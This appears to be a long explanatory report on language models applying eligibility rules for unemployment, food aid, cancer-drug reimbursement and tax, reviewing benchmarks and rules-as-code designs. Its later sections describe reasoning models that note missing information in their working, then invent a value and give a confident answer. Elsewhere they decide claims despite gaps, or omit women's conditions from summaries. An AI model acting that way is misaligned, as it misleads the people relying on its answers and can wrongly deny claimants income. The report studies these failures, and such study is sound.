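Whether "no" is a mistake depends on what the reader may infer when a file doesn't mention something, and professions differ on this. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, by Seo, Kim and Kim, presents the Korean drug benchmark, which has three outcomes, and discusses a file with no record of earlier cancer treatment. To a clinician, that may suggest the patient has never had any, because doctors normally write down something so important. The clinician can also ask the patient and change the plan if the answer is a surprise. An administrator has to show evidence for each condition and can't draw a conclusion either way, since the record may be missing only because another hospital holds it and nobody has requested it.

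In one of the benchmark's examples, Korean insurance covers the drug topotecan on its own for recurrent cervical cancer as a second-line treatment, meaning that the patient has already had another one. If the file has no record of earlier treatment, a reader who takes that to mean "never treated" will conclude that topotecan is the first treatment and reject the claim, while a reader who takes it as missing evidence will leave the claim undetermined until someone finds out about any earlier treatment.

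Whether a model should treat a missing fact as a "no" depends on the setting. For the patient summaries that He and colleagues used, the instructions allow a model to infer that a condition is absent if a note would normally mention it. Martin and colleagues' basic prompt requires a "No" whenever the narrative contains no mention or indication of a circumstance. That works for national statistics, where a few missed cases make a count slightly too low. In a benefits system, it would lead to a finding against an applicant who didn't think to mention something.

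A record's silence about a fact is good evidence against it only if the record would probably mention the fact if it were true. A complete payroll list that omits someone's name is decent evidence that they weren't on the payroll. But if a claim form had no question about objections, its silence is no evidence of whether the worker objected. It is therefore safer for the model to record only "file silent" during extraction and leave the consequence to the program's rules on proof.

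### What a supporting quotation can catch

Requiring a quotation for every value helps guard against invention, because an ordinary program can check whether the quoted words occur in the file. If no email exists, the model must either leave the quotation blank or make one up, and a made-up quotation will normally fail the check. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) applied this test to about 5.4 million quotations in a database of plant and animal traits, and 90.12 percent matched their source word for word. Some of the failures came from formatting, so a mismatch justifies a second look but doesn't prove that the model invented the quotation.

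Larger models now copy accurately, but the words they copy often don't support everything they assert. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from official guidelines and support each claim with a quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98 percent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 percent. The best result, from GPT-5 mini, was 78.3 percent. When a claim wasn't fully supported, it usually contained a detail that the quotation lacked. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the sentence it quoted recommended the aspirin without mentioning the week.

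Most of these details had support in passages the model had already read. When Zhang and colleagues searched those passages, they found enough support to raise Claude Opus 5's figure to 85.1 percent. But the adjudicator still needs a quotation that supports each detail. If the table says "objected in writing on March 2" and quotes "I told my manager I wouldn't accept it", the quotation is real but doesn't prove that the objection was in writing or made on that date. Giving each detail its own row and quotation fixes this. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a system that enforces a similar rule for numbers. Its code rejects a numerical comparison unless each figure comes with a quoted value and a period, and the periods match.

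A genuine, complete quotation can still mislead. Martin and colleagues also asked for supporting text, but their models still classed a case as an argument because a boyfriend had "confronted" a woman about getting help for her addiction. The rest of the sentence, about plans to ask her employer for assistance, suggests that he was being supportive. In the Caldwell case, the words "stole time" would have passed a quotation check despite the employer's signature on the form. *VERGE* (2026), a system that looks for symptoms of colorectal cancer in clinical notes, checks separately whether the quoted words are in the note and whether their interpretation is clinically valid. It also records whose condition the words describe.

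None of these checks catches omissions, because a missed sentence leaves no quotation to check. Partly for this reason, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, had two models separately extract 76 items from engineering test records and compared the results. Every error by one of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was a missing list entry. Comparison exposes an omission only if the other model found the fact, and two models may well overlook the same offhand remark.

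Asking a model to review the finished work doesn't help much either. Fox and colleagues made pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error and tested whether a checking model would score the flawed note lower. Eight versions of the checker did so in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission. Guessing would get 50 percent. The checkers had to answer without a reasoning step, so these results may understate what current models can do.

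Results improved when the checker first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One such method flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of the sound ones. Another flagged 36.9 percent and 6.2 percent. Both missed most omissions, but the approach suits eligibility work because the rule already lists what to look for. "Did the worker say anything to the employer about the new rate before leaving?" gives a model something more definite to search for than "Is anything missing?" A second search of this kind makes sense for every item marked "file silent" before anyone writes to the claimant.

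### Summaries written before anyone consults the rule

Which facts are material depends on the rule, so a model that summarises a long file without the rule can keep only what seems important in general. From the worker's three pages, it would probably keep the pay cut, the money worries and the resignation. It could easily drop "Told Dana Monday I wasn't doing it for $25", which looks like incidental detail. Anyone working from the summary would then find no record of the objection, and even a better model couldn't recover it. At best, the agency would ask the worker for something they have already said.

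A summary can also keep a fact but state it too vaguely for the rule to be applied. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took a London council's care notes on 617 older people and made a second version of each set with the gender swapped. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths. Any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model, because the notes were otherwise the same.

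Meta's Llama 3 treated men and women alike. Google's Gemma used about 5 percent more physical-health terms and 8 percent more mental-health terms for men. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications", which is too vague for anyone to apply a rule about delirium. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had added one that wasn't in the notes, so Gemma was mostly leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing men's. Both were small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current products, but they show that two models of the same generation can differ sharply on the same notes.

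People who write summaries lose facts too. Fox and colleagues used AI to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

The UK Home Office has tested AI summaries of asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages, in real cases. The tool used a model based on GPT-4, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, so it is some generations old. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024, with 334 cases in the test group and 95 in a comparison group. Officials with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster on average, and a sample check found decisions of similar quality in both groups.

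However, specialists had already read every summary and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the comparison can't show what happens when a faulty summary reaches an official. The Home Office doesn't say how many of the faults were omissions, and Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that their distribution by nationality, language and complexity is unknown. In a survey, 23 percent of users weren't fully confident in the remaining summaries. The Home Office analysed only 26 responses, so that is probably six people.

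A Home Office minister stated that officials must still read all the evidence, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). That should catch any fact the summary omits, provided officials read as closely as they would have without it. The pilot tool made checking harder than necessary because its designers left out references to the transcript to keep the system simple. Some officials said they saved little time as a result. With a page number beside each statement, they could have gone straight to the applicant's own words.

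## Applying the rule: the model's own reasoning or a program

After a model has found the facts in a file, either the model or an ordinary computer program can apply the rule to them. In the first approach, the model reads the rule and the facts and writes down the outcome. In the second, the model fills in a set of fields and the program determines the outcome from them. The model may misread the file in either case, but the choice affects which other errors can occur and how easily a reviewer can spot them.

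### One rule, two arrangements

Under a simplified version of the rule in the pay-cut case, a worker who quits qualifies if they earned at least $2,500 in the past 18 months, the employer cut their pay unreasonably, and they objected before leaving. Suppose wage records show that this worker earned $90,000.

If the model applies the rule itself, it might answer, "The claimant is eligible. A cut of 29 percent is unreasonable, and the claimant promptly rejected it." The model is guessing that the claimant promptly rejected the cut, but the answer doesn't distinguish this guess from the rest.

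If a program decides, the model only fills in the fields:

| Field | Value from the model | Test in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in the past 18 months | $90,000 | at least $2,500 |
| Pay cut unreasonable | yes | must be "yes" |
| Objected before leaving | (empty) | must be "yes" |

The program joins the three tests with "and". If its programmers used the three-valued logic described earlier and the model leaves the unknown field empty, the program returns "undetermined" and can name that field. If the model instead enters "yes" because people who quit within a week have usually complained first, the program returns "eligible", and its output doesn't show that the model guessed. The "yes" for "unreasonable" is also a legal judgment, although the table records it as a fact.

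### Nine sections of tax law

Researchers have compared the two arrangements most often on tax law, using a benchmark called SARA (the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment). Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020) introduced it in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*. They took nine sections of the US Internal Revenue Code, on topics such as tax rates, marital status, dependents and deductions. They removed highly specific provisions and made sure the remaining sections referred only to one another. They then wrote 376 short cases. In 276 of them, the task is to decide whether a statement about the law follows from the facts, and in the other 100 it is to calculate how much tax someone owes.

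In one of the 100 cases, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017 and her husband Bob had no income. They file separately. The edited statutes let Alice deduct $3,000 as a standard deduction and $2,000 as her own exemption. Because Bob had no income, she can also deduct $2,000 for him, which leaves $32,212 in taxable income. The tax is $2,767.50 plus 28 percent of the taxable income above $18,450, for a total of $6,621. Someone who overlooks Bob's exemption will get $7,181.

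Holzenberger and colleagues also translated the statutes and cases by hand into Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and then poses a query. A wedding, for example, becomes an event with two participants and a start date. The Prolog version answered all 376 cases correctly, which shows that the rules can run as a program. But because people had translated the facts too, the result does not measure how well a machine would read them. Holzenberger and colleagues listed the need to translate the facts by hand as one limitation of their program, along with the need for experts to write it and the risk that a small mistake would cause "catastrophic failure".

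SARA later became part of LegalBench, a larger collection that accepts any tax amount within 10 percent of the right one. So $7,181 counts as correct for Alice, even though the calculation leaves out an exemption and the result is $560 too high.

The early results are now mostly of historical interest. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested ten ways of prompting GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. The best got 71 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, compared with 50 for always giving the same answer. The tests left out questions about tax amounts because GPT-3 was so poor at arithmetic with large numbers.

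Models from 2025 could do the arithmetic. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) counted an answer as correct only if it matched to the dollar. GPT-5 got 76 of the 100 amounts right by its own reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 got 74 and GPT-4.1 got 48. GPT-4.1 scored only 24 percent on almost the same cases in *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025), even though answers within 10 percent counted as correct. The most likely explanation is that the first study let the model write out its working and the second asked for the amount straight away.

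The most recent scores show the same split. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, tested six models on 91 of the cases and allowed them to return only a number, or nothing if the facts didn't settle the amount:

| Model | Reasons before answering | Within 10% | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | yes | 96.7% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | yes | 93.4% | 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 91.6% | 82.4% |
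| Kimi K2.5 | yes | 89.4% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | no | 29.7% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 17.9% | 4.4% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are capable models, but in this setup they had to give the amount without working it out first. An agency could easily impose the same limit by accident if it connects a model to a form with a single box for the outcome. Newer models are now available, so the best possible score is probably higher.

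Scores are lower on harder cases. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 35 difficult SARA tax amounts and required answers to be within a dollar. The best score was 41.2 percent for a model using its own reasoning (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 44.4 percent for a model that wrote a program (OpenAI's o3). With so few cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

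None of these scores measures whether a model will notice that facts are missing, which is what a benefits office most needs to know. Holzenberger and colleagues edited the statutes, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe the whole dataset as designed to avoid ambiguity, with a single correct answer to every question. In SARA, a marriage is ongoing by default if the case mentions a wedding and no divorce or death. That default is harmless in a benchmark, but a real file may contain a marriage certificate from 1998 and no later record of whether the couple is still married. A high score on SARA is good evidence only that a model can follow cross-references, exceptions and rate tables when the facts are complete.

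### Exceptions to exceptions

Benefit rules often contain an exception that has its own exception. In *Confidently Wrong* (July 2026), Simpson, Kozak and Doake tested models on 225 short cases with rules of this kind. Their company, Aethis, makes an eligibility engine, which the paper presents as the remedy. Two of the four sets of cases used real British naturalisation rules. The third used an invented law on spacecraft crews, and the fourth used an invented construction insurance policy modelled on clauses from the London market.

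Under the spacecraft law, a crew member needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but not for orbital missions. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. A person therefore passes this part of the law in any of three ways:

(500 hours and a licence) or (aged 60 or over and not orbital) or (1,000 hours)

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails the first two tests and passes the third, so the answer is "eligible". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 gave the right answer each time. The Claude models apparently applied an age condition to the exemption for experienced pilots.

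Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right, and all seven errors were wrongful denials. Simpson and colleagues ran those seven cases ten times each, and the model was wrong in all 70 attempts, so a majority vote over several runs would not have helped. They then told the model to evaluate each exemption separately. Its wrongful denials fell from seven to four, but it also made 20 wrongful approvals, including one for a person with 499 hours, and its score fell to 44 out of 68.

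By April, most of the problem had gone. With the same prompt and model name, Opus 4.6 now scored 67 out of 68. The newer Opus 4.7 got everything right, but Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. GPT-5.4 had missed two of the 58 insurance cases in March and missed none in April. Nobody had announced a change to these models. Simpson and colleagues see this as the real difficulty, because an agency that tests a model in March may be running something slightly different in April. They also wrote 20 harder insurance cases, on which four setups scored between 18 and 20, and three of the four failed the same case.

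The engine scored 100 percent on all the cases, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. The correct answers came from the team's own encoding of the rules, which the engine also uses, so the score shows only that the software runs as programmed. A non-lawyer wrote the insurance cases, and the team added some of the spacecraft cases after seeing where models failed. Every model also received the facts as ready-made fields, so none had to extract details such as the pilot's hours from a letter. The leading models made no mistakes on the two sets based on real naturalisation rules.

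### A nationality law as a program

The idea of running a statute as a program is much older than language models. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published a Prolog version of the British Nationality Act 1981, which Simpson and colleagues call a foundational result for the field. Under one of the Act's main rules, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent was a British citizen or settled in the country.

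Prolog works backwards from the question. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program looks for a rule that concludes he is a citizen, then tries to prove each of its conditions. Some conditions lead to further rules, such as the definition of "settled". Others, such as Peter's place of birth, are facts that no rule can supply, so the British program prompted the user for them. If Peter was born in France, this rule fails at once and the program does not check his parents under it.

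Rules that contain "not" can cause problems. Standard Prolog treats "not X" as true whenever it tries to prove X and fails, which is called negation as failure. This is sensible when the stored facts are complete, as in a full payroll list. Sometimes the law also works this way. The Nationality Act deems a newborn found abandoned in the country to have a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown", so failure to prove the contrary is the legal test.

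When a case file is incomplete, the same method treats anything the file doesn't establish as false, so the outcome can depend on which of two similar conditions the programmer writes. Colorado's guidance requires that the worker objected to the new pay and didn't accept the changed terms. Suppose the file has no information on either. If the programmer writes only "the worker objected", the program can't prove the objection and denies the claim. If the programmer writes only "the worker did not accept the new terms", the program can't prove acceptance, so it concludes that the worker didn't accept and approves the claim.

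Asking the user helps only if the user knows the answer. If the screen offers just "yes" and "no", someone who doesn't know will probably pick "no", and the program can't distinguish that answer from a real "no". Every field therefore needs a "don't know" option.

### When the model does the translating

Writing legal rules as programs is now called rules as code, and governments in New Zealand, France and Germany have backed such projects. The obstacle used to be labor, because experts had to translate the statute and then someone had to translate every case. Language models might do either job, but so far they have been much better at translating cases than statutes.

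Jurayj and colleagues used SARA's 100 tax amounts to test how models translate the facts of a case, with and without also having to translate the statutes. In one setup, the model read the statutes and the case and translated both into a Prolog program. In another, it received the experts' Prolog version of the statutes and the five most similar cases, already translated, and only had to translate the facts of the new case. The researchers counted any program that crashed or ran for more than ten seconds as a refusal to answer.

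| Model | Own reasoning | Model writes rules and facts | Experts' rules, model writes facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 right, 52 wrong | 39 right, 31 wrong, 30 unanswered | 87 right, 8 wrong, 5 unanswered |
| o3 | 56 right, 44 wrong | 75 right, 15 wrong, 10 unanswered | 81 right, 13 wrong, 6 unanswered |
| GPT-5 | 76 right, 24 wrong | 53 right, 13 wrong, 34 unanswered | 86 right, 9 wrong, 5 unanswered |
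| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 right, 26 wrong | 38 right, 10 wrong, 52 unanswered | 40 right, 16 wrong, 44 unanswered |

GPT-4.1 gained the most from the experts' rules, going from 48 right answers to 87. GPT-5 gave fewer right answers when it had to write the whole program than when it reasoned directly, but it also gave fewer wrong ones, because many of its faulty programs didn't run. DeepSeek-R1 did best without a program. With hand-translated facts, the experts' rules give the right answer every time, so the wrong answers in the last column must come from the models' translation of the cases, not from applying the law.

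Jurayj and colleagues also estimated how much wrong answers cost, which a count of right answers doesn't show. If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the amount overpaid. If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10 percent, whichever is larger, the cost is a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall. Smaller understatements cost nothing. A refusal costs $270, the average amount an American spends on filing. In Alice's case, an answer of $7,181 would cost $560, a refusal $270, and an answer of zero about $1,324.

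The average cost over the 100 cases is the price a company would have to charge to break even if it covered its customers' losses. A system that refused every case would have to charge $270. When GPT-5 relied on its own reasoning, the price was $299, worse than refusing everything, though a few large errors make that figure very uncertain. With the experts' rules, GPT-5's price fell to $15.78. The paper's discussion attributes this price to a version that answered only when two attempts agreed, but the results report it for a single attempt and $29.28 for the version with two attempts. These prices exclude the time experts spent translating the statutes. An agency would also need different cost figures, since losing food aid for a month hurts a family more than the dollar amount suggests.

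Requiring agreement looks more useful when the two attempts use different methods. Jurayj and colleagues also accepted an answer from GPT-4.1 only if its own reasoning and the program with the experts' rules gave the same amount. The two methods agreed in 47 cases, and all 47 answers were right. The system achieved this accuracy by leaving the other 53 cases, more than half the total, for someone else to decide.

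### An error that repeats

Sadowski and Chudziak (2025) also had a model write the program, but only once. OpenAI's o1 turned the tax statutes into a list of fields, a set of rules and a calculator, and other models then filled in the fields for each case. For models that don't reason before answering, the average share of answers within the 10 percent allowance rose from 18.8 percent to 76.4 percent. It was 58.3 percent when they wrote new code for every case.

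Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason first, scored lower with the shared program (77.1 percent) than alone (82.3 percent) or with code it wrote itself (96.9 percent). This was at least partly because the list of fields had none for itemized deductions. In one case, Alice earned $33,408 and had four itemized deductions totaling $9,582. The model recorded her income but left out the deductions, so the program overstated her tax. The program also overstated the tax in other cases with itemized deductions.

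No field was empty, so a check for empty fields would have found nothing. The letter to Alice would have looked complete. A model that reasons through the whole file itself might notice an unexpected deduction.

Another fault came from an unwritten requirement that records name each person's spouse, which the calculator needed to add a couple's incomes together. The models often recorded that Alice was married and filing jointly but not whom she had married, because the list of fields didn't mark the spouse's name as required. Anyone who designs such a form should therefore write down which fields must appear together and have the program reject any record that includes only some of them.

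### Food-aid rules

Tax law is unusually tidy, so tests on benefit rules are more relevant here. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a system that checks decisions an agency has already made. It tests whether the explanation in a decision letter fits the rules of CalFresh, California's version of the food-aid program SNAP. A model translates each provision of the state's manual into a logical rule, with its citation attached, and translates the agency's explanation in the same way. A solver, a program that looks for contradictions among logical statements, then tests whether the rule, the facts, the explanation and the outcome can all be true together. If they can't, it lists the provisions involved in the conflict.

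In their worked example, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month at Target and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, totaling $2,678.41. The system compared this total with the $2,082 limit and found that the explanation supported the outcome. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the gross income provision.

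Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla did this with 50 decisions from state appeal hearings, testing each with its real outcome and with the opposite one. The system was right 97.7 percent of the time. That is encouraging, but reversing the outcome creates an obvious contradiction, such as approving someone because they earn too much. Errors in real letters are usually subtler, such as counting income that the rules exclude. The test also used only cases that depended on a single provision. Passing it shows only that a letter is consistent with the facts it contains, which may be wrong.

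The program's fields hide two problems in the San Diego case. One is that the hearing record has two income limits for a household of one, the ordinary limit of $1,354 and a higher limit of $2,082 for people who qualify through a separate route. This man's income was over both, but for someone with an income of $1,700, the choice of limit could decide the case. A field labelled "gross income limit" doesn't show that anyone chose between them.

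The other problem is the income figure. California counts income only if it is "reasonably certain" to arrive. The man testified that his unemployment benefits might end that month. Without them, his income would have been $728.11, far below either limit. Someone had to judge how likely the payments were to continue before entering $2,678.41. The county may well have judged correctly, and the hearing upheld its decision. But the solver was given only the number, so it couldn't check that judgment. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that welfare law contains standards and discretionary judgments that symbolic rules can't fully capture.

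### Weighing the two

Accuracy alone, once a strong argument for the program, is now a fairly weak one, at least for models that reason before they answer. The closest thing to a fair test is a second experiment by Simpson and colleagues, on 949 LegalBench cases that they hadn't written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 871 right by itself and 900 right when it filled in fields for the company's engine. Of the 29 extra right answers, 21 came from two of the three tasks that the team had chosen because they suited the engine. On the six tasks drawn at random, Claude got 796 of 850 right by itself and 804 with the engine. The engine also had the benefit of expert guidance that the team had refined on similar cases.

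A program helps most when someone has prepared rules and examples in advance. Dou and colleagues gave o3 80 difficult questions about airline baggage fees. It scored 37.8 percent by its own reasoning and only 18.5 percent when it had to write a program from scratch. With worked examples of such programs, it scored 90.8 percent. Having experts write rules and examples is reasonable for an agency with a few rules and many thousands of claims, but harder to justify for a rule that comes up twice a year.

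The better arguments for a program concern the errors that remain. A program gives the same result for the same fields every time, even if a supplier updates the model. A reviewer can follow its steps, whereas the reasoning a model writes out isn't always what produced its answer. In the tests by Dou and colleagues, models that wrote programs more often failed to answer, while models that reasoned directly gave more wrong answers. A crash at least sends the case to a person. But it is a poor substitute for a proper "undetermined" result, because a program can crash on a complete file and run without error on one with a missing fact.

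The case against a program is strongest for conditions such as "good cause" or "unreasonable". If one of these becomes a yes-or-no field, the model still makes the judgment, but it answers in one word and explains less than it would in a paragraph. In the pay-cut case, a designer could replace "unreasonable" with fields for the size of the cut, the local rate, the employer's finances and the treatment of colleagues. Those would be easier to check, but Colorado's list of considerations is open-ended, so no formula over the four fields could settle every case. It seems more honest to have the program handle the earnings, dates and exceptions, then stop at the judgment and present the relevant facts to whoever has to make it.

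A model that reasons case by case tends to make scattered errors, and an appeal that exposes one may not help find the others. A mistake in a program affects everyone with the same facts, as Robodebt's division by 26 did. But once someone finds the mistake, the agency can correct the code, rerun the old files and list the people whose outcomes changed. If it reran the files through a model instead, some outcomes might change only because the model had changed, and the agency would have to work out which changes were corrections.

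## Missing facts: how often models guess, and how a check before deciding changes that

A model that can calculate a tax bill exactly may still decide a claim when the file lacks a material fact. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often this happens with eligibility rules, one on unemployment claims in Colorado and one on cancer drugs in South Korea. In both, models did well on complete files and much worse on those they should have left undecided.

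### The Colorado benchmark

In April 2026, Afane and colleagues released their benchmark of 250 questions on Colorado unemployment law, which they wrote using the state agency's training materials for adjudicators. Some questions describe a claim, such as a resignation or a dismissal for misconduct, and others ask about a legal provision in general. In 56 percent of all the questions, the researchers withheld one to four critical facts, so the correct answer was "inconclusive", their word for undetermined. The rest included every fact needed to answer.

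The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents. All four received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance through retrieval.

| System | All questions | Complete | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 | 48% | 90% | 15% |
| GPT 5.2 | 54% | 85% | 30% |
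| NotebookLM | 44% | 90% | 8% |

The average score on the undetermined questions was 15 percent, but the baseline prompt quoted earlier asked for a "clear determination" and offered no third option. The scores therefore reflect what happens when someone types in a case and asks for a ruling, which is probably how many people would use such a tool. They don't measure what the models can do when the prompt lets them withhold a decision.

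Models recognised incomplete cases much more often when more facts were missing. GPT 5.2 recognised 70 percent of the cases that lacked four facts, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each recognised 7 percent of those that lacked only one. A controlled experiment from October 2026 suggests that a file with a single gap misleads models because it looks almost complete.

For that experiment, *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) used medical scoring systems. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. Two or more points means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so is at high risk whatever the other items show. A patient with high blood pressure, no heart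 failure and no diabetes, whose age and stroke history are unknown, could have anywhere from one to four points, so the result is undetermined.

The models saw two cases, one settled by the available facts and one left undetermined, and had to pick the settled one. Without a reasoning step, GPT-5.5 chose wrongly in 34.2 percent of pairs. When the researchers added a relevant fact to the undetermined case that still didn't settle it, the error rate rose to 52.5 percent. Reasoning greatly reduced errors, but the added fact still raised Claude Opus 4.5's error rate from 12.5 to 23.3 percent at its highest tested reasoning setting. GPT-5.5's error rate at its maximum setting rose from 1.7 to 5 percent, which could be chance. A long and helpful claim form that never mentions the objection may therefore be riskier than one with less information.

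### A prompt that defines the third answer

The Korean benchmark avoids the main weakness of the Colorado baseline because its prompt defines all three outcomes. Seo and colleagues took 74 drug regimens for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer from the national reimbursement guidelines of February 2026. For each regimen they wrote one eligible, one ineligible and one undetermined case, 222 in total. In the ineligible and undetermined cases, only one or two conditions were unmet or lacked information. The prompt told the model to answer "undeterminable" if no condition was explicitly unmet but at least one couldn't be assessed because information was missing.

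Each of six models answered every case three times, and the majority answer counted. All six recognised at least 93 percent of the eligible cases and 86 percent of the ineligible ones. Their answers to the 74 undetermined cases were as follows:

| Model | Correctly undetermined | Approved | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 (70.3%) | 21 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 (56.8%) | 31 | 1 |
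| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 (55.4%) | 33 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 41 (55.4%) | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 (52.7%) | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 (44.6%) | 37 | 4 |

These scores are far above Colorado's 15 percent. Naming the third option very likely explains part of the difference, but the models, rules and cases also differ, so the comparison can't show how much.

The six models made 235 errors. In 196 of them (83.4 percent), the model guessed missing information, which Seo and colleagues call information gap-filling. In another 20, it misapplied a condition. In the remaining 19, it answered "undeterminable" although the file settled the case. Most of those 19 cases were ineligible because one condition clearly failed, but the models based their answer on another condition that was unknown.

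Results also varied by rule. The models together recognised 78.9 percent of the undetermined cases for cervical cancer, 63.5 percent for ovarian cancer and only 16.7 percent for uterine cancer, where a single regimen can have up to 11 conditions. One condition on certain immune-system drugs is that the hospital must be on a list of approved institutions. This condition appears only in the footnotes, and most models missed it every time.

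### Approval in Korea, denial in Colorado

Of the 196 guesses in the Korean test, 188 were approvals. In the Colorado test, Sonnet 4.5 called the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 undetermined cases (68 percent), although none of those files contained a disqualifying fact. The proportions of wrongful approvals and denials varied among the other systems in the Colorado test.

The Korean prompt probably explains much of this contrast. It reserves "ineligible" for cases in which a condition is explicitly not met, and undetermined cases are designed to contain no such condition. If a model overlooks the missing fact, every condition it checks appears to be met, and the only label left is "eligible". The footnote errors fit this account. A model that misses the requirement that the hospital be on a list won't count the hospital's absence from the file against the patient.

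Colorado's baseline prompt defined neither outcome. A model could reasonably read "is the claimant eligible?" as "has the claimant shown that they are eligible?" If the file didn't mention an objection, the model would then treat that as the claimant's failure to prove one. Many of the cases also begin with someone quitting or losing a job over misconduct, which may suggest disqualification.

The wording and the type of case seem a more likely explanation than a quirk of one model, because in the Korean test Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, later models from the same company, together denied only one of their 148 undetermined cases. The company may also have changed the models' behavior between versions, though. Running one model on the same files under both prompts would settle the question with fairly little effort, but neither team did so.

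Wrongful approvals and wrongful denials can harm different parties. In Korea, the insurer reviews claims after treatment and can refuse the whole drug cost, about $2,200 to $4,400 per cycle, so a wrongful approval by a hospital's own software can leave the hospital with the bill. In Colorado, a wrongful denial stops a worker's income. An agency should therefore check a model for both kinds of error on the agency's own rules before relying on the model's reputation for being strict or lenient.

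### Noticing the gap and deciding anyway

Some of the guessing may come from how developers train models to reason. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually train it on problems with a known solution and reward it for reaching that solution, so it gets no reward for withholding an answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models withhold an answer when a question has no definite one, using 20 sets of questions that included more than 35,000 of this kind. In its opening example, an owner has a prescription of 5 milligrams per kilogram for a dog and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. The paper compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models withheld answers 24 percent less often on average, and the drop appeared even in mathematics and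 science, the subjects of much of their training. A longer reasoning budget raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally left performance on unanswerable ones the same or worse. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer.

Those models are from early 2025 or before, but more recent work has found the same pattern in newer open models. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) measured separately whether a model noticed that information was missing and whether it then withheld an answer. A version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained on problems with missing information noticed the gap in 77.8 percent of those problems but withheld an answer in only 63.6 percent.

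*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a 36-minute phone call whose rate falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The question omits the initial rate. A reasoning model typically notes the omission within a few sentences, but then makes up a rate and gives an exact price. When the small model Qwen3-4B had identified a missing fact, it still answered more than 40% of the time.

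People seem to stop sooner than reasoning models when a question lacks the facts needed to answer it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) analysed 83 participants, who spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones and judged both kinds well above chance. The reasoning models, all fairly small, did worse. They needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, and much of the rest looked redundant.

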